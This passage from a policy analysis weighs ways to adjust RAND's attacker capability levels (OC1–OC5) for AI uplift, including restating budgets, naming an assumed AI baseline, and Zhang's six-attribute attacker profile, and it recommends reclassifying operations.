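| State the assumed AI | Quick, and easy to understand | Assessors can count AI twice |
| Score attributes separately | Shows uneven attackers as they are | Gives no order of severity |

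**Reclassifying operations** applies the capability reading of the OC levels throughout. It keeps RAND's 2024 descriptions of the teams, so the existing security levels still match them.

However, if AI raises most attackers to a higher level, the lower levels stop being useful. Suppose a company used to face 900 attempts a year at OC1, 80 at OC2 and 20 at OC3. If AI raised nine in ten of the OC1 and OC2 attempts to OC3, the company would face 90 at OC1, 8 at OC2 and 902 at OC3. SL1 and SL2 would then be designed for less than a tenth of the attempts, and "OC3" would cover both a student with $900 and a gang with $1 million. Reported incidents don't suggest that this has happened yet. The comparison with professionals will also get harder, since an assessor in 2030 will have to imagine what they could do with six-year-old tools.

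**Revising the figures.** RAND could instead cut each team's staff and budget to what the team would now need to match its 2024 capability. For software-only attacks, the new OC3 budget might be close to the old OC1 budget. But AI hasn't made it much cheaper to bribe an employee or enter a building, so a budget that was right for software would be far too low for other attacks. New figures would also go out of date quickly. If the price of the same work halves every six months, a budget that is correct in January will be four times what the team needs a year later.

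Revising the levels would also change what existing policies promise. A policy that refers to "OC3 groups as defined by RAND" would cover different attackers after RAND published new figures, even though its wording hadn't changed. RAND could prevent this by numbering its editions, but only if policy writers cited the numbers.

**Stating the assumed AI.** A requirement could describe "the OC3 team, using the best AI systems on sale in December 2026". This fix is the easiest to explain, and it describes the gang that a developer might really face. Anthropic's policy provides a precedent for stating an AI baseline. Its threshold for new weapons depends on whether a model could replace a rare specialist whom a team would otherwise need, and the policy suggests judging that need as if no AI models better than those of 2023 existed.

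A the requirement should not count AI twice. Suppose an assessor moves the student with an agent up to OC3 because he does as well as ten professionals did in 2024. If the requirement then gives those ten professionals agents too, the developer has to defend against a much stronger team, which the student no longer matches, and he might fall back to OC1 or OC2. Both comparisons are legitimate, but an assessor who takes the student's level from the first and the developer's defences from the second will overstate the defences needed against him. The draft requirement avoids this by counting AI when it assigns the attacker a level and leaving it out of the reference teams.

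The choice of AI system is also difficult. A requirement that names one model will soon be too weak, while one that refers to the best model available will get stricter without anyone deciding it should. A compromise is to refer to the best model available on a fixed date and review that date regularly.

Zhang scores an attacker separately on six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has five tiers, except infrastructure, which has four. Zhang based the tiers partly on data about real attacks, such as the cost of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe and how long intruders spend in a network before anyone detects them.

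The next table places RAND's teams in three of these attributes, taking "several" as four.

| RAND team | Organisation | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Tier 1: up to 4 people | Tier 1: under $1,000 | Tier 2: a day to a week |
| OC2 | Tier 1 | Tier 2: $1,000–$50,000 | Tier 3: a week to a month |
| OC3 | Tier 2: 4–12 people | Tier 3: $50,000–$1 million | Tier 4: 1–6 months |
| OC4 | Border of tiers 4 and 5: 100 people | Tier 4: $1 million–$10 million | Tier 5: over 6 months |
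| OC5 | Tier 5: over 100 people | Tier 5: over $10 million | Tier 5 |

RAND's definitions don't specify attackers' skill with AI, so that row would be blank and the missing assumption would be easy to see. Zhang also reduces the risk of counting AI twice by defining prior knowledge as what attackers know without AI.

Separate scores are most useful for attackers who have much more of one resource than another. Zhang gives the example of a criminal group of five with $50,000 to $1 million, rented infrastructure and less than a week for the attack. RAND's scale would put the group's money at OC3 and its time at OC1, but an assessor would have to choose a single level. With six scores, the assessor can record both and see that the group would probably gain most from an AI system that quickly supplied the knowledge it lacked.

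But the six attributes allow 12,500 profiles with no rule for ranking them, so a developer can't derive a security level from a profile or tell whether a patient, poor attacker is worse than a rich, hurried one. The scheme is also a poor fit for theft by states, because Zhang designed it for people who misuse openly available models. It has no attribute for legal cover or intercepted communications, and it gives a $20 million operation the same score for money as a $1 billion one.

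For most requirements, reclassifying operations is the best of the four options because it preserves the link between the OC levels and the defences. The requirement should state the assumed AI beside the level as the reason for choosing it, and can include a profile when the expected attacker's capabilities are very uneven. Zhang also proposes that developers record their assumptions about attackers before running an evaluation, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. This would help with security requirements too. If the developer in the opening example had registered its interpretation along with its promise, it couldn't have switched to a more convenient one after the theft.
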